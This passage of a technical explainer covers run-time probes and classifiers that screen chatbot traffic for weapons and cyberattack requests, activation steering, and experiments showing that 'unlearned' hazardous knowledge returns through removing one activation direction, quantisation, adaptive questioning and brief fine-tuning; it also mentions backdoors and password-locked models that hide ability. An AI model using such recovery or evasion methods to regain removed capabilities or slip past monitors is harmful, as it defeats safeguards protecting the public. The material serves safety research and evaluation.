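After Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions that excluded the life sciences, REX had the lowest score in all six combinations of model and topic. Qwen3.5's biology score rose from 32.4% to 42.8% with REX, and from 44.1% to 78.3% with the best competing method, a separately tuned version of RMU. To get REX's result, though, Jin and colleagues put the copies back before the fine-tuning and deleted them again afterwards, so that the copies would absorb whatever the fine-tuning taught the model about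 the target.

A developer can do that before releasing a model, but someone who downloads the released version doesn't have the copies. When Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the version without copies directly, the biology score rose to 63.0% on Qwen3.5, 64.6% on Intern-S2 and 55.7% on Gemma 4. The fine-tuning data contained no life science, yet on Qwen3.5 it undid 60% of the original reduction. These scores were still 16 points lower than those of models treated with RMU alone, so deleting the copies had a lasting effect. Jin and colleagues did not report fine-tuning on hazardous text, which an attacker would use.

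## Reading activations at run time to block a capability

Apart from feature clamping, the methods described so far change the model's weights. A company that runs its own model can instead leave the weights unchanged and check the model's activations as it runs. A probe uses the activations to score how likely each exchange between a user and the model is to be harmful. When the score is high, the company can refuse the request, send the exchange to a slower and more accurate check, or hand it to a weaker model.

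### Turning activations into a score

The simplest probe applies the logistic regression introduced earlier to the activation $h_t$ at each token $t$:

$$p_t = \sigma(z_t), \qquad z_t = w \cdot h_t + b$$

If the toy activation is (2, 1, 3), $w$ is the virology direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and $b$ is −3, then the logit $z_t$ is −1 and the probability $p_t$ is 0.27. The developer can take the activation from one layer or join the activations of several layers into one vector.

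The developer also has to combine the scores of many tokens into one decision. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens, of which ten in a row form a harmful request. Those ten have a logit of 4 and the rest have −1. The average is −0.95, so the prompt looks harmless. Taking the highest single logit would catch it, but would also flag a harmless prompt in which one odd token has a logit of 6. A better rule is to average over every window of ten tokens and take the highest average, which is 4 for the harmful prompt and −0.3 for the harmless one.

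Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, refined this rule at Google DeepMind by letting the probe learn which tokens matter. Their preferred probe first passes each activation through a small MLP, giving $y_j$, and then computes

$$\max_t \; \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j\,(v \cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j}, \qquad a_j = e^{\,q \cdot y_j}$$

The learned vector $v$ determines each token's score, and $q$ determines the token's weight within the window. The probe uses ten such pairs of vectors.

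*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that Anthropic built to score replies as the model writes them. In training, the probe averages the logits of the last 16 tokens. In use, it keeps a running average, $m_t = \alpha z_t + (1-\alpha)\,m_{t-1}$, so it stores only one number between tokens.

Training such a probe is awkward because each label covers a whole exchange. If two exchanges begin identically and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the score for the shared opening towards 0.5, although the opening is harmless. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the loss at each token by

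$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged logit and $\tau$, which they set to 1, controls how uneven the weights are. If an exchange had only two scored tokens, with averaged logits of −3 and 3, the first would get 0.25% of the weight. The probe can then score the opening as harmless at almost no cost. A confident false alarm gets a large weight, which suits a system where a single flag stops the reply.

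### Why a probe is cheap

A probe uses activations the model already computes to produce a reply, so the only extra work is multiplying them by the probe's weights. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier would take about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. A separate classifier has to process the text from scratch, and larger classifiers need more computation. Kramár and colleagues note that using an equally capable model to monitor every exchange could double the cost of the service.

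Anthropic's earlier system, which *Constitutional Classifiers++* set out to improve, used separate classifiers. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the system added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

### Anthropic's probe and classifier

Cunningham and colleagues first tested a probe on its own, using activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4. They set its threshold so that it flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and ran it on about 7,000 exchanges in which testers had sought help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. The probe did better than a small separate classifier and almost as well as one three times that size, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. Probes that read fewer layers did worse. The tests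 counted an attack as stopped if the probe flagged it at any point in the reply, which may understate the success rate. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did.

Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone or combining the two classifiers. The probe's scores correlated less closely with the Haiku classifier's than the two classifiers' scores did with each other, so the probe and the Haiku classifier could each catch some of what the other missed.

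The final system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, runs the probe on everything and sends an exchange to the Haiku classifier only if the probe's score passes a threshold. It then decides on the basis of

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

In a December 2025 trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. The table compares this system with three that use only separate classifiers. A high-risk attack is one that got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

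| System | Cost relative to the first row | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

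The cost column shows compute relative to the previous system, not to the model itself. If the previous system added about 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, as reported in 2025, the new one adds less than 1%.

The evidence on compute savings is stronger than the evidence on security. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and none found one method that got detailed answers to all eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues describe its rate of high-risk attacks, 0.005 per thousand attempts, as the lowest of the four systems, but that rate is based on one successful attack. If the attempts are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, which includes the rates of all the other systems. The probe seems to have greatly reduced the compute the defence needs without making it obviously weaker.

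### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues worked on the harder problem of distinguishing requests for help with cyberattacks from the very similar requests that programmers and security staff make every day. Their probes read one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash and score only the user's input. They trained the probes on short prompts and tested them on other kinds of text, including prompts of up to about a million tokens. They compared the probes with Gemini models prompted to act as classifiers.

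| Classifier | Ordinary short requests flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Short attacks missed | Attacks in long prompts missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 1.05% | 11.41% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe, whole prompt | 0.3% | 10.07% | 9.98% | 87.88% | 3.53% |
| Preferred probe, windows of ten | 0.7% | 6.71% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 2.64% |
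| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.09% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.71% | 16.01% | 13.42% | 2.21% |

The last column averages the errors over all the test sets, including several not shown here, and counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. By this measure, the preferred probe did about as well as the two Gemini classifiers and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. On long prompts, most of the improvement came from using windows. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also worked, with a weighted error of 2.38%, but training cost 22 times as much.

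The preferred probe can also be combined with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe alone classifies cases where its score is very low or very high, and Flash classifies the rest. Passing 8% of cases to Flash gave a lower error than using either one alone, though the margins of error were wide. In Anthropic's system, by contrast, a high probe score always leads to a second check.

Google has since put probes based on this work into Gemini products. The results cover only cyberattacks, and Kramár and colleagues did not test whether a probe could stop a reply partway through. They also found that no single design was best on every test set, so the same probe may not do as well on biology.

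### How many harmless requests a probe blocks

The low error rates in these tests can still mean many mistakes, because nearly all requests to a general chatbot are harmless. If a fraction $\pi$ of requests is harmful, the number of harmless requests blocked for each harmful one caught is

$$\frac{\text{false alarm rate} \times (1-\pi)}{\text{catch rate} \times \pi}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service receives a million requests a day and 100 of them are harmful. A probe that catches 90% of harmful requests and flags 0.5% of harmless ones would catch 90 and wrongly flag about 5,000. If every flag led to a refusal, the service would block about 56 harmless requests for each harmful one it caught. If harmful requests were ten times as common, it would block about 6 harmless requests for each harmful one.

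A second check reduces the problem. Suppose a slower classifier checks only the 5,090 flagged requests and blocks 90% of the harmful ones and 2% of the harmless ones. The service then blocks 81 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones, and runs the slower classifier on only about 0.5% of its traffic. This assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. If the probe wrongly flags a harmless question about viruses, the classifier may wrongly flag it too, so the correlation that Cunningham and colleagues measured matters for false alarms as well as for missed attacks.

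A refusal rate of 0.05% in production means 500 refusals per million requests. If only 100 of those million requests were harmful, at least 400 of the refusals would be mistakes. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on what happens to flagged requests, since a biologist loses less by getting an answer from a weaker model than by being refused.

### Neurons as ready-made detectors

Training a probe requires labelled examples, which a developer may not have for a new kind of misuse. In their second post on neurons, Shone and Dunlap tested whether a model's existing neurons could detect harmful text without further training. They picked neurons with either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search, based on the passages that made the neurons fire, automated descriptions of the neurons, and what they added to the model's output. In open-weight models, these neurons generally detected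 harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

A developer could therefore use neurons as a stopgap while collecting examples to train a probe. Neurons can also serve as inputs to a trained detector. *LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used linear probes to find safety-related neurons in many layers, then trained a detector to combine them. The detector substantially outperformed open-source models built to detect harmful content, with 250 times fewer trainable parameters.

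### Steering the model as it writes

A probe only reads activations. Steering changes them, by adding a vector at one or more layers while the model generates text:

$$h' = h + \alpha s$$

*What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) describes the usual method for steering refusals. The researcher computes $s$ from a difference between average activations and adds it at every token. A positive $\alpha$ makes the model more likely to refuse, and a negative one makes it more likely to comply.

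Steering adds a fixed amount $\alpha$ of a direction to every activation, whereas ablation subtracts only as much of the direction as is present. Suppose refusal lies along (0, 0, 1) and $\alpha$ is 5. Steering changes the toy activation (2, 1, 3) to (2, 1, 8), and it adds the same 5 when the prompt asks for a cake recipe. *PatchBench* (2026) included this kind of always-on steering as a control. The steered models refused harmful prompts at a high rate but gave noticeably worse answers to harmless ones.

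Estimates of how much steering reduces general ability vary with the method and the behaviour. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested a method that steers only when an activation falls on the wrong side of a boundary. On Llama-3.3-70B, steering towards compassion largely preserved general ability, but steering towards honesty lowered the MMLU score by 16 points. Neutral text fell on the wrong side of the honesty boundary, so the method steered harmless inputs too. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that scores on MMLU and a factual quiz typically changed by less than 5%, although one changed by 12.3 points. It also found that steering could make jailbreaks more successful.

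Such benchmarks may also understate the damage. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) used steering to try to switch off backdoors (hidden behaviours set off by a trigger) in 16 models. They found that multiple-choice tests can miss harm to a model's written answers. Steering along a direction built from questions that Anthropic had used to detect backdoors also worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction that is useful for detection may therefore be a poor one for control.

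A developer can limit the side effects of steering by applying it only when a probe's score is high, much as conditional clamping acts only when a chosen feature fires. But once a probe has flagged a harmful request, refusing it is simpler and doesn't risk a garbled answer. Steering makes more sense for adjusting a general tendency in every reply.

### Where run-time checks apply

Because the probe is separate from the weights, a company can turn it off for vetted researchers without training another model. GRAM also allows this, since Anthropic can keep or delete the module for each topic. A company can also retrain a probe when testers find a weakness, and will probably have to whenever it updates the model, because the activations will have changed.

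Attackers can evade such monitors, as Rathi and Radford note when they argue for filtering the training data instead. The monitors also work only while the developer runs the model, because the knowledge is still in the weights.

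## Tests of whether removed knowledge is still in the model

A low WMDP score after RMU or a localised edit could mean that the knowledge was removed or only suppressed. One way to tell is to look for it without further training, by changing the question format, examining the probabilities the model assigns to the answers, or undoing part of the edit. If this recovers the right answers, the information was still in the weights, provided the test didn't supply it.

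### Choosing a letter and recognising an answer

The standard WMDP score depends on which of the letters A to D the model finds most probable. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) describes an alternative that ignores the letters and measures how probable the model finds the text of each option. Given the question $q$, the score of an option $a$ is

$$\frac{1}{|a|}\,\log \Pr(a \mid q)$$

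where $|a|$ is the number of tokens in the option. The option with the highest score counts as the model's answer. Without the division, long options would tend to lose, because every extra token lowers the total probability. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) calls this approach cloze scoring and notes that the model never sees the other options, so their order can't affect the result.

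Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unlearned model gives the letter A a probability of 0.28 and the correct letter, B, only 0.22, so it gets the question wrong. The options can instead be scored by the average log probability of their tokens when their text follows the question. If the two tokens of option B have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, its score is (ln 0.5 + ln 0.2) / 2 = −1.15. If the three tokens of option A have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3, its score is −1.34. If C and D also score lower than B, the model ranks the right answer first.

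The two results can differ because choosing a letter takes extra steps. The model has to read four options, match one to its stored knowledge, and produce its letter. An edit that disrupts any of these steps lowers the letter score even if the fact is still in the model. The lettered prompt also contains all four options, so an edit that acts on hazardous text may cause more disruption there.

The choice of answer format can reverse a study's conclusion. According to *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, fine-tuning restored the original accuracy when researchers scored answer letters, but accuracy did not recover similarly when they scored answer texts. A reader would conclude from the letter scores alone that unlearning had hidden the knowledge, but might conclude from the text scores alone that much of it was gone.

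Letter scores can also hide a real loss, because a model that knows nothing still gets about 25% by guessing. *POPS* (2026) reports scores for a model that handles images and text, before and after unlearning. The model's letter accuracy fell only from 43.5% to 40.2%, while its accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions fell from 25.7% to 14.5%. Even after subtracting 25 points from each letter score to account for guessing, the relative drop was 18% on letters and 44% on blanks.

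### What a forced letter measures

A model might also choose a wrong letter because it is refusing to help. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev and colleagues tested this on two ordinary chat models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They rewrote the WMDP questions without options and asked each question eight or ten times. The models refused a substantial share of these open questions but almost never refused the lettered versions. The models chose the correct letter about as often on questions they usually refused in open form as on those they never refused.

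Epifantsev and colleagues then estimated, at each layer, which token each model would output. In Llama, the probability of the correct letter rose sharply between layers 15 and 18. On open questions, the probability of the first token of a refusal rose gradually from about layer 11 to layer 25, but it did not rise this way when the model had to give a letter. The instruction to reply with a single letter was the main cause of this difference. On questions that Llama usually refused, adding the instruction lowered the probability of starting a refusal from about 0.5 to 0.05.

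They also switched off the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters. The probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of a refusal rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. The effect was much weaker in Qwen. So requiring a model to answer with a letter mainly tests whether it can retrieve the knowledge, and ordinary refusal is unlikely to explain a low WMDP score after unlearning. But neither model had been through unlearning, which could change the balance between answering and refusing.

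A model can score at chance on a multiple-choice test even when it still contains the knowledge to answer nearly every question. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on 129 two-option questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a statement that the user meant to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would produce. Steering against a single refusal feature, which had been lowering the model's attention to the correct option, brought accuracy back to 93%. Goel and colleagues present this work as preliminary.

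### Reaching the same fact by another route

A more sensitive test uses the scores of all the options, not only the winner. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) defines a margin for each question,

$$m = s(a^\star) - \max_{a \neq a^\star} s(a)$$

where $s$ is the log probability of an option's letter and $a^\star$ is the correct option. A positive margin means that the model prefers the right answer. The study also records whether the right answer came first, second, third or last. If a model has lost a set of facts, each position should occur about a quarter of the time. If the right answer comes last in 60% of cases, the model is avoiding it, not guessing.

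Another check is to reorder the answer options in multiple-choice questions. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) tested ten questions with their four options in all 24 orders, for a total of 240 variants. The model answered 227 correctly before unlearning and 114 afterwards. Random guessing would get about 60 right. Unlearning therefore made retrieval much less reliable without eliminating it, though ten questions are too few for a precise figure.

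Test results also depend on the language and script of the questions. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) tested a model that had unlearned a set of facts in English. The model passed the forgetting test in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Roman letters, but failed when the same questions were in Hindi's own script. Unlearning in Hindi did not carry over consistently to the other languages. Sondej and Yang similarly found that updating a fact about Paris in English had much less effect on the same fact in Russian or Portuguese.

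A model that fails direct questions about removed knowledge may still reveal that knowledge when asked indirectly. For example, a model that no longer names the author of a novel might still name the country where that author was born. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) compared direct questions with questions that require several linked facts. For five unlearning methods, including RMU, the questions requiring linked facts recovered more supposedly forgotten facts in most of the models tested. A developer who asks only direct questions will therefore tend to overestimate how much a model has forgotten.

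But a model may recognise an answer without being able to work it out. *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning* (2026) studied models that write out a solution before giving a final answer. Unlearning made the steps of the correct solution less probable but its final answer more probable. With the stronger of two updates, the average log probability per token of the final answer rose by 0.975, which multiplies the typical token's probability by about 2.7. In a closer look at the weaker update, eight problems went from right to wrong, but the correct final answer did not become less probable in any of them.

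Tests of answer probabilities are therefore good at showing that information remains in the weights, but less good at showing that a user could get useful help from it.

### An audit of 23 unlearned models

Shone and Dunlap applied several of these ideas to public models that had gone through unlearning on WMDP's cybersecurity material, to find out how each method lowered the score and whether the facts were still in the models. The figures come from an account of the audit by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026).

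Some of the models scored close to 25% when they had to choose a letter, which looks like complete forgetting. Shone and Dunlap then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the answer texts. In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer still ranked first on most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

Unlearning had lowered the scores in two main ways. In the first, cybersecurity text acts like a backdoor trigger. It disturbs the model's activations, which disrupts the later computation. The methods that looked most successful on the letter test worked this way.

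The disturbance can be simple. On cybersecurity questions, unlearning had shifted the activations as a whole in one direction. When Shone and Dunlap removed only that direction for two methods, K-FADE and CUT, the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%. CUT, RMU's predecessor, trains the model to make this kind of shift, so it makes sense that subtracting one direction would undo much of its effect.

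This is strong evidence of suppression. The direction is the same for every question, so it can't encode which option is right. The recovered answers must have come from the rest of the model. The remaining gap is harder to interpret, because it could reflect lost knowledge or damage that a single direction doesn't capture.

*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* reports a similar result from an earlier test on RMU. Removing one direction from the residual stream mostly restored the model's coherence on hazardous topics and recovered a significant proportion, but not all, of its hazardous knowledge. The post therefore divides RMU's effect into a shallow part, which fills the residual stream with junk, and a deeper part, which keeps some knowledge inaccessible after the junk is removed.

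The second mechanism in the audit blocks the answer near the end of the network. Shone and Dunlap found it in four methods: gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the forget set less probable; NPO and SimNPO, two gentler variants; and TAR, which was designed to resist retraining. In these models the right answer seems to form partway through the network, and the late layers then suppress it. Neurons that were already active on all kinds of text became 3 to 50 times as active, and in TAR some became hundreds of times as active. Strengthening such broadly active neurons is a crude way to block one topic and probably affects other abilities.

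Each model had about 460,000 neurons. In several of them, returning a few dozen neurons to their state before unlearning was enough to make some of the suppressed answers rank first again. The change that hid those answers was small and concentrated, while the knowledge behind them was elsewhere and largely intact. The method is more useful for diagnosis than as an attack, because it requires knowing how the neurons behaved in the original model, and anyone who has that model has no reason to repair the unlearned one.

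The count of 14 models needs a baseline, because some WMDP answers can be guessed. Sondej and Yang asked a Claude model what distinguished the cybersecurity questions on which accuracy recovered most easily. It suggested that the right answers often were the most specific options and described how software behaves. General knowledge of computing might be enough to answer many of those questions.

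The forget set may also be a poor match for the questions. *SHRED* (2026) checked whether any long word from each correct answer appeared in the texts that developers use for unlearning. It found a match for 92.9% of the biology answers but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity answers, and many of the matches were coincidences. So some of the answers that survived in the audit may concern facts that the training never targeted. The fault would then lie with the data rather than the method, although the model would still know the answers. A poor match can't explain the results for K-FADE and CUT, where answers lost first place and then regained it.

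### Persistent questioning

Most users can't see a model's activations or the probabilities it assigns to chosen texts, so it also matters what they can learn by asking it questions. *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (Microsoft Research and the University of Massachusetts, 2026) compared standard tests of unlearning with changed questions and strategic prompts. The unlearned models scored high on forget quality, which measures how successful the forgetting looks on a standard test. But they leaked between 73% and 84% of the facts under adaptive questioning, in which each question can build on earlier replies (the highest figure was 84.3%, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts*, 2026).

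Before unlearning, the original model leaked 87.5%. Unlearning reduced leakage by about 3 to 15 percentage points, so the unlearned models still leaked at least 83% as much as the original. A developer who saw only the forget-quality scores would have expected almost no leakage.

Unlike the neuron audit, persistent questioning can give away part of the answer. A series of hints might lead even a model that never learned a fact to the right reply. If such a model reached 40% under the same questioning, the original model's true knowledge would account for 47.5 points of its score. An unlearned model that leaked 73% would have kept 33 of those points, or 69%. Most of the knowledge would still be accessible, but less than the raw figures suggest.

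The study covered facts that a model can state in a sentence. Adaptive questioning might work less well on a long laboratory procedure, because an error at any step can spoil the result and the questioner may not know enough to notice it.

### Rounding the weights

Suppressed knowledge can also come back by accident. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, so that a model needs less memory and can run on cheaper hardware. Zhang and colleagues showed at the ICLR conference in 2025 that this ordinary step can restore unlearned content. They tested unlearning methods that also train the model to preserve its other abilities. On average, the unlearned models retained 21% of the content at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantisation.

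Their explanation is that these methods change the weights very little, because large changes would damage the abilities the developer wants to keep. Suppose the permitted values are 0.1 apart, and unlearning moves a weight from 0.33 to 0.31. Both round to 0.3, so the quantised model has the same weight it would have had without unlearning. With 8 bits there are 256 values, about 0.006 apart over the same range, so the two weights round to different values. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found that 8-bit quantisation had much less effect.

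Rounding a model's weights can only discard information, so the return of removed knowledge after rounding is some of the clearest evidence that it was still in the weights. It also shows that the two halves of the goal set out earlier can conflict, because a small edit may be lost in rounding and a larger one may harm other abilities. Zhang and colleagues proposed making larger changes, but only to the parts of the model most relevant to the forget set, which brings back the problem of finding those parts.

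The provider of a hosted model can test the exact version it serves. The developer of an open-weight model cannot control which version people run, because others routinely publish quantised copies within days of a release. A low score at full precision may therefore apply to a version that few people use.

### What a failed recovery proves

When these tests recover an answer that the questions didn't give away, the model still had the information. A failure is harder to interpret, because the knowledge may be gone or the test may have been too weak to reach it.

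The automated string searches described earlier failed against RMU, but Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) later showed that jailbreaks which had previously failed against unlearning could succeed when applied carefully. The model was the same, so the different results came from better attacks.

If 300 independent attempts of one kind all fail, the success rate for that kind of attempt is probably below 1%, since a 1% rate would give only a 5% chance of no successes. But these failures don't show how often a different kind of attempt, such as asking in another script or removing a direction, would succeed.

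A better check is to try the test on a model known to have the hidden ability. In 2024, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues built "password-locked" models by training a model to imitate a weaker one unless the prompt contained a password. They therefore knew that the full ability was present and how well the model performed with it. Suppose a locked model scores 20% without the password and 80% with it. An elicitation method that raises the score to 65% without the password has recovered three quarters of the hidden ability. If a method raises the score only to 25%, its failure to recover knowledge from an unlearned model is no reason to be confident that the knowledge is gone.

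The opposite control is a model that never learned the material, such as the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*. A sound test should recover little from this model, and any answers it does recover come from hints, guesswork or general knowledge.

Even a test that passes both checks covers only some ways of hiding a capability. A password lock is a deliberate switch, whereas unlearning might scatter the hidden capability across many weights, so a method that recovers it from a password-locked model could fail on an unlearned one. In the audit, nine of the 23 models did not rank the correct answer first on most of the questions they could previously answer. Some of those nine may have lost the knowledge, but the K-FADE and CUT results show how far the correct answer can rise in such a ranking once a researcher removes the right direction.

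If a wide range of prompts fails to elicit the removed knowledge, that is somewhat reassuring for a hosted model, even if the knowledge is still there. It is much less reassuring for an open-weight model, because anyone can train it further. Deeb and Roger, like Proud and Fram, used further training to look for knowledge that unlearning had left in the model.

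## How capabilities return after further training

Retraining a model is a stronger test of unlearning than asking it questions, because training can undo whatever keeps the model from using its stored knowledge. Fast recovery also suggests that the knowledge was suppressed rather than removed, since suppressed knowledge may need only a small correction. If training on a few examples restores hundreds of facts that the examples don't contain, those facts were still in the weights.

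A toy model shows how retraining on one suppressed fact can restore another. Suppose the model stores two facts as the numbers 2 and 3, and multiplies both by a shared gate before answering. With the gate at 1, both answers are right. Suppression lowers the gate to 0.1, so the answers fall to 0.2 and 0.3. We then retrain on the first fact alone, using squared error and a step size of 0.1. The gradient for the gate is −2 × (2 − 0.2) × 2 = −7.2, which raises the gate to 0.82 and the second answer from 0.3 to 2.46.

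Removing the capability would instead set both stored numbers to 0 and leave the gate at 1. The same training step would then raise the first number to 0.4 and leave the second at 0.

*Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) proposes that leading unlearning methods work much like the gate, by adding one inhibitor that many facts share. Training that weakens the inhibitor for some facts would then release the others too. That would fit Shone and Dunlap's finding that subtracting a single direction brought back many answers at once.

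### Measuring recovery

How quickly a model recovers a capability means little without a comparison. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) point out that the number of steps a model takes to recover isn't enough to tell whether the knowledge was hidden or gone. A method that merely slows down fine-tuning would also appear to have removed the knowledge.

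The natural comparison for a treated model is one that never learned the material. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) fine-tuned both kinds of model on a tenth of the forget set and measured how much of an answer each had to be given before it could reproduce the rest. The model trained without the forget set stayed poor at this throughout, while a model treated with RMU and an ordinary optimiser recovered the ability. The selective gradient masking experiments used filtered models in a similar way. But few developers can afford to train a second large model just for comparison.

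A simpler measure is the recovery share, the fraction of the lost accuracy that an attack brings back:

$$\text{recovery share} = \frac{A_{\text{attack}} - A_{\text{removed}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{removed}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{original}}$ is the accuracy before unlearning, $A_{\text{removed}}$ the accuracy after it, and $A_{\text{attack}}$ the accuracy after retraining. In one experiment with Zephyr-7B, RMU lowered the WMDP biology score from 64.4% to 29.9%, and retraining on five examples raised it to 62.4%. The recovery share is

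$$\frac{62.4 - 29.9}{64.4 - 29.9} = \frac{32.5}{34.5} = 0.94$$

The recovery share can mislead when methods start from different levels. Suppose a model scores 70%. One method lowers the score to 60%, and an attack returns it to 65%. Another lowers it to 30%, and the attack returns it to 50%. Both methods have a recovery share of 0.5. The attack regains four times as many points against the second method but still leaves the attacker with a less capable model. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore compares the scores after the attack for methods with matched starting accuracies.

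A model can also have a low recovery share because unlearning broke it. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports relearning attacks on 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B that had undergone unlearning on WMDP material. The RMU version's accuracy rose by 27 points. Some other versions recovered little, but only because unlearning had wrecked their general behaviour. Judged by relearning alone, these versions would have looked the most secure.

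### Recovery from a handful of examples

The Zephyr-7B figures come from Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. They compared two unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, with DPO, a common way to train refusals using pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They then fine-tuned the models through small adapters on 5 to 1,000 examples, some from the hazardous forget set and some from harmless text.

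The table gives WMDP biology scores, with the recovery share in brackets. The original model scored 64.4%.

| Method | After removal | After 5 hazardous examples | After 10 harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 62.4% (0.94) | 61.6% (0.92) |
| NPO | 29.5% | 47.4% (0.51) | 52.7% (0.66) |
| DPO (refusal training) | 27.9% | 57.3% (0.81) | 57.0% (0.80) |

The attack went through its data three times, updating the model after each example, so five examples meant 15 updates and ten meant 30. That is far too little training to teach a model the answers to several hundred biology questions. The harmless examples contained none of the hazardous facts, yet training on 1,000 of them restored the full score for all three methods.

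Łucki and colleagues call the harmless examples unrelated, but the examples came from WMDP's biology retain set, so they were still about biology. For NPO and DPO, they were also multiple-choice questions, like the test. Some of the recovery may therefore come from practice at answering biology questions with a letter. But practice with the format can't supply the facts, so the unlearning still failed to remove them.

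RMU was easier to reverse than ordinary refusal training, even though it was meant to go deeper than refusals. NPO held up better, but it had also lowered the MMLU score from 58.1% to 52.1%, so some of the capability that the attack failed to recover may have been lost to general damage. Łucki and colleagues saw signs of deeper unlearning in NPO and suggested combining its approach with methods that work on representations.

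How much unlearned knowledge returns depends on which harmless data an attacker or customer uses for fine-tuning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) tested models that had unlearned facts about invented authors, comparing fine-tuning text on the same topic as those facts with text that had a similar sentence structure. The similarly structured text consistently restored more of the facts. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, it restored the forgotten keywords within a few updates, while text on the same topic recovered nothing even with long training. A provider that screens customers' training data for dangerous topics could therefore miss the data most likely to undo its unlearning.

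A model can behave almost perfectly before further training and still regain the capability. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a model to imitate one that had never seen the unwanted information, but a few steps of fine-tuning reversed the effect.

### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

A handful of examples can't teach much, but an attacker may use thousands, and then it becomes unclear whether the model is remembering or learning. Deeb and Roger designed a test that allows heavy retraining without this ambiguity:

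1. Collect facts that nobody could infer from one another, and apply unlearning to all of them.
2. Divide them at random into a training part, $T$, and a held-out part, $V$.
3. Retrain the model on $T$.
4. Measure its accuracy on $V$.

One dataset consists of twentieth-century events and their years, split into facts used for retraining ($T$) and held-out facts ($V$). Learning that Pac-Man came out in 1980 doesn't help anyone work out that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975. If retraining on the first fact brings back the second, the second must have come from the weights. Retraining on $T$ can teach the model to attempt answers again and to use the question format, but not the answers in $V$.

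The test approximates a strict definition of removal. If $Y$ is the answer to a question and $U(\theta)$ are the weights after unlearning, the information is gone only when

$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, the unlearned weights should not be predictably different. The definition suits only facts that are practically impossible to guess.

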